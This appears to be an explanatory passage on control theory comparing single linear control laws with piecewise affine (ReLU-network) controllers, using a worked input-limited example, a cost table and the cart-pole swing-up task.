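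The vector z contains the planned inputs. If we know which constraints bind, meaning they hold with equality at the solution, we can find z by solving a set of linear equations. The state x appears only on the right-hand side of these equations, so z is an affine function of x. This formula is correct as long as the other constraints hold and relaxing any binding constraint would not increase the cost. Both conditions are linear inequalities in x, so the formula applies on a polytope. When a different set of constraints binds, a different affine formula applies.

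The list of binding constraints plays the same role as an activation pattern. Vega and colleagues point out that the match is exact for a network with one hidden layer. A ReLU outputs max(0, a), which is the number z ≥ 0 closest to a, and the constraint z ≥ 0 is binding (z = 0) exactly when the neuron is off.

A system with one state variable shows what a single law gives up. Let x⁺ = x + u, with u limited to between −1 and 1, and let the cost be the sum of x² + 2u² over all steps. Without the limit, the best law is u = −0.5x, and the total cost from x is 2x². This law respects the limit for states between −2 and 2. Beyond 2, the cost would keep falling if u could go below −1, so the best available input is −1. The optimal law is therefore

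u = 1 for x < −2, u = −0.5x for −2 ≤ x ≤ 2, u = −1 for x > 2

Two neurons reproduce it exactly: u = −1 + 0.5·max(0, 2 − x) − 0.5·max(0, −2 − x).

Now require one linear law u = −kx that respects the limit for all states up to a distance X from the target. The gain k can't exceed 1/X, and the total cost from x is (1 + 2k²)/(2k − k²) times x². Comparing this with the optimal law gives:

| Range X | Largest gain | Distance left after each step | Extra cost near the target | Extra cost from the edge |
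|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 50% | none | none |
| 5 | 0.2 | 80% | 50% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 90% | 168% | 33% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 95% | 415% | 42% |

Most of the loss occurs near the target, where the single law's low gain leaves much of the available control unused. For X = 10, the single law takes 44 steps to bring the state from 10 to within 0.1 of the target, while the optimal law takes 13. A steady disturbance w shifts the resting point by w/k, where k is the gain, so a disturbance of 0.1 shifts it by 1 under the single law and 0.2 under the optimal law.

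If the system is unstable, a single law also has a limited range. For x⁺ = 1.2x + u with the same limit, the gain must exceed 0.2 to stabilise the system, so the law respects the limit only up to some distance below 5. With k = 0.25 the range is 4, and the distance shrinks by only 5% per step. (No controller can save a state beyond 5, because the system then moves outward faster than the largest input can pull it back.)

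In the first example, the motor clips its input, so a network that computes −0.5x everywhere still produces the optimal law. The network then has one region, but the closed loop still has three laws, and a prediction for a start at 10 must account for two of them. With several state variables, clipping the unconstrained law isn't optimal in general, because a good controller brakes before it reaches a limit.

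### Swinging up a pole

A controller can need more than one law for reasons other than limits. In the cart-pole swing-up task, the pole starts hanging below the cart, and the controller has to swing it up and balance it by pushing the cart back and forth. Vega and colleagues trained a piecewise affine policy, equivalent to a ReLU network with one hidden layer, on batches of 128 simulated runs. From five starts near the hanging position, both this policy and an ordinary ReLU network with one hidden layer swung the pole up and balanced it.

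The geometry shows why one linear law is not enough. Let θ be the pole's angle from upright, l its length, g the acceleration due to gravity, and A the acceleration of the cart. If the pole's mass is all at its tip, then

l·θ̈ = g·sin θ − A·cos θ

Near upright, cos θ is close to 1, so moving the cart towards the side to which the pole leans brings the pole back up. A linear law needs an angle term kθ with k larger than g to overcome gravity. Below the horizontal, cos θ is negative, so the same push swings the pole further away from θ = 0, but a linear law can't reverse the sign of its angle term there. The term also grows with the angle, so when the pole hangs at θ = π, it is more than three times the acceleration due to gravity.

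Every such linear law also fails from at least one starting state. To keep the cart near the middle of the track, the law needs a term c·p, where p is the cart's position. If the pole hangs at rest and the cart is still at p = −kπ/c, this term cancels the angle term kπ, so the controller applies no force and neither the cart nor the pole moves. This position may lie beyond the end of a real track.

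Wabartha and Pineau's controller with eight laws solved a version of the same task. It used some laws to swing the pole up and mainly one to balance it, though it sometimes alternated between that law and another while balancing. So the eigenvalues of the main law alone wouldn't prove that the pole stays up, because switching between two laws can be unstable even if each is stable on its own.

### One region near the target, several further out

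One compromise is to use a single linear law near the target and allow more laws elsewhere. The optimal controller for x⁺ = x + u already has this form, and the proof that it converges is short. Between −2 and 2, the state halves at every step, so it stays in that region. Further out, the distance to the target falls by exactly 1 per step, so every start within 10 of the target enters the inner region after at most eight steps. Inside that region, the engineer can predict offsets and the effects of disturbances from a single gain. This gain is five times as large as the one a single law could use over the whole range.

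For trained networks, the last-layer repair sets the inner region's gain to the LQR gain, and a LinCon grid with the target in the middle of a box fixes the region's size. The alignment penalty could also help if it were stronger for states near the target, but Yang and colleagues applied it evenly. The pendulum controllers of Fernandez and colleagues, which have a built-in linear region around the upright position, come closest to this arrangement.

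Unlike a single law, a controller with an inner region requires the engineer to prove that every starting state reaches that region, which may be infeasible for a system with many state variables. The controller can perform as well as an unrestricted network, or nearly as well, provided that the inner region isn't too large. In the example, the optimal inner region ends at a distance of 2, where the input reaches its limit. To extend it to 4, the engineer would have to halve the gain, and the distance would then shrink by only a quarter per step instead of half.
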